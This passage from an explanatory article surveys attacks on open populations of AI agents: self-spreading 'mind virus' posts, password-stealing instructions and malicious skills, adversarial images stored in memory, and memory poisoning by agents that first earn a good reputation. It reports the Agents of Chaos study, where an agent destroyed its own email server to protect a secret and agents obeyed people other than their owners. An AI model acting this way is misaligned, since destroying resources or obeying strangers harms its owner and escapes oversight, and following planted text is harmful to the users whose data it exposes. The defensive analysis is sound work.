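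A post asking for encryption is poor evidence of agents' goals, because an agent may have written it unprompted, its owner may have told it what to write, or a person may have posted it through the agent's account. The text could be the same in each case, so counting posts can't establish how much of the activity was human. An investigator would need records of each owner's instructions and of which program sent each post.

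About one in every 700 posts in the *Mind Viruses* archive is an attempt to start a mind virus, which is text written to make agents spread it. The count excludes other hostile posts, such as one that tells agents to send their owners' passwords to a stranger without also telling them to pass the message on.

Such a post works only if a model follows its instructions. If a site leaked the keys that agents use to log in, an attacker could post as any of them without deceiving a model, and the site's owner would have to fix it like any other leak. Add-on skills carry both risks. A skill's code can steal passwords as soon as it runs, as ordinary malware does, and its written instructions can change what the model does afterwards.

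*Agents of Chaos* (Bau Lab, 2026) tested OpenClaw agents more directly. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents, which their owners and other people could contact by email or Discord. The researchers tried impersonation, resource exhaustion, and injections through memory and outside files.

One agent, Ash, ran on the model Kimi K2.5. It consistently refused more than 14 versions of a prompt injection, but in another case it destroyed its own email server to protect a secret. In other cases, agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, and someone posed as an owner. Ash would have scored well on a safety test that used only standard injections, and the test would have missed the more damaging behaviour.

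### The missing test with images

None of the attacks described for these populations used an image. Emergence's researchers used links and text, Cognizant planted a written document, and the Moltbook search covered text posts. Several of the models can process images, and agents that browse the web will encounter images, but nobody appears to have released a perturbed image into an open population and followed it for days.

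The result would depend heavily on how the agents store what they find. A text-only memory might keep a description of a perturbed photograph but would lose the perturbation. Any false statement the photograph made the agent write could still persist and spread. A memory that stores the original file would preserve the attack itself, potentially for much longer than the ten-image albums in *Agent Smith*.

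A test would need to count stored copies of the adversarial image as well as harmful outputs, because agents with different owners may use different models, and an agent's software can forward an image that has no effect on that agent's model.

### Why owners might accept the risk

An open system lets services from different owners work together, so one company doesn't have to build them all. For example, an agent can get a price from a supplier's agent or arrange a delivery with a courier's. Excluding strangers' agents is the surest way to avoid attacks from them, but it also prevents these exchanges.

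It could even make the purchasing desk safer in one respect, because if a supplier's agent returned prices in a strict format, the web reader would not have to process a page full of photographs.

The mixed town also provides some evidence that mixing models helps. Some agents that committed dozens or hundreds of harmful or unwanted acts a day in single-model towns almost stopped when placed alongside other models. However, the Grok agents committed violent or unlawful acts more often than the others in the mixed town. Because there was only one such town, it is impossible to tell whether the combination of models, the agents' early encounters or chance made the difference.

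### Identity, reputation and separate memories

Agents in an open group need a way to decide whom to believe. Verified identities would help against the forged memo and the message that appeared to come from a neighbour, since both relied on a false sender. They wouldn't help against a link from a stranger whom the agents choose to trust, or against a genuine neighbour that an attacker has deceived. For agents like Ash, the system would also have to verify who the owner is and what other people may ask for.

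Reputation systems rate agents on their past behaviour. Their main weakness is that an attacker can abandon a bad reputation if new identities are free, or create a hundred agents that recommend one another. Requiring a deposit or a verified owner would make this harder, but would also keep out some honest newcomers.

An attacker can earn a good reputation before attacking. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) studies a malicious member of a three-agent team that debates each task over two rounds. The team works through ten tasks before the one the attacker wants to influence, and the payload enters the team's memory in the stored record of a task it has solved. In some runs, a harmless agent replaces the malicious one before the final task, to separate the record's effect from the agent's. In those runs, lowering the departed agent's reputation wouldn't help unless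 the team also distrusted the records that agent had left.

*MAPLE-Guard* attaches data to stored memories that records where each one came from, where it applies, its lifecycle stage and which earlier memories it derives from. An operator who identifies a bad record could use this data to find the memories derived from it and quarantine them too.

Lineage is harder to record when a model rewrites what it retrieves. With nearly 59,000 tokens in an average call, software can't easily tell which part of the context shaped a new memory. If it lists everything in the context as a parent, one bad record will soon make a large share of the memory suspect, but if it lists only what the model cites, it will miss some contaminated memories.

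Emergence's researchers propose separating agents' memories and tools more strictly and running security tests for longer, according to Techno-Science. The 46-hour case supports longer tests. The evidence for separation is weaker because the towns differed mainly in their models. A fair test would compare towns that differ only in whether their agents share memories.

Separation would have to restrict who can write to a memory as well as who can read it. An explainer from Princeton University on attacks against Eliza, an agent that can handle cryptocurrency, describes secretly altering the agent's saved memory as far more dangerous than ordinary direct or indirect injection. Blocking all shared writing would stop useful warnings along with planted instructions. Agents could instead share warnings in a fixed format that gives a blocked address to the browser's filter but never places it in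 a model's context.
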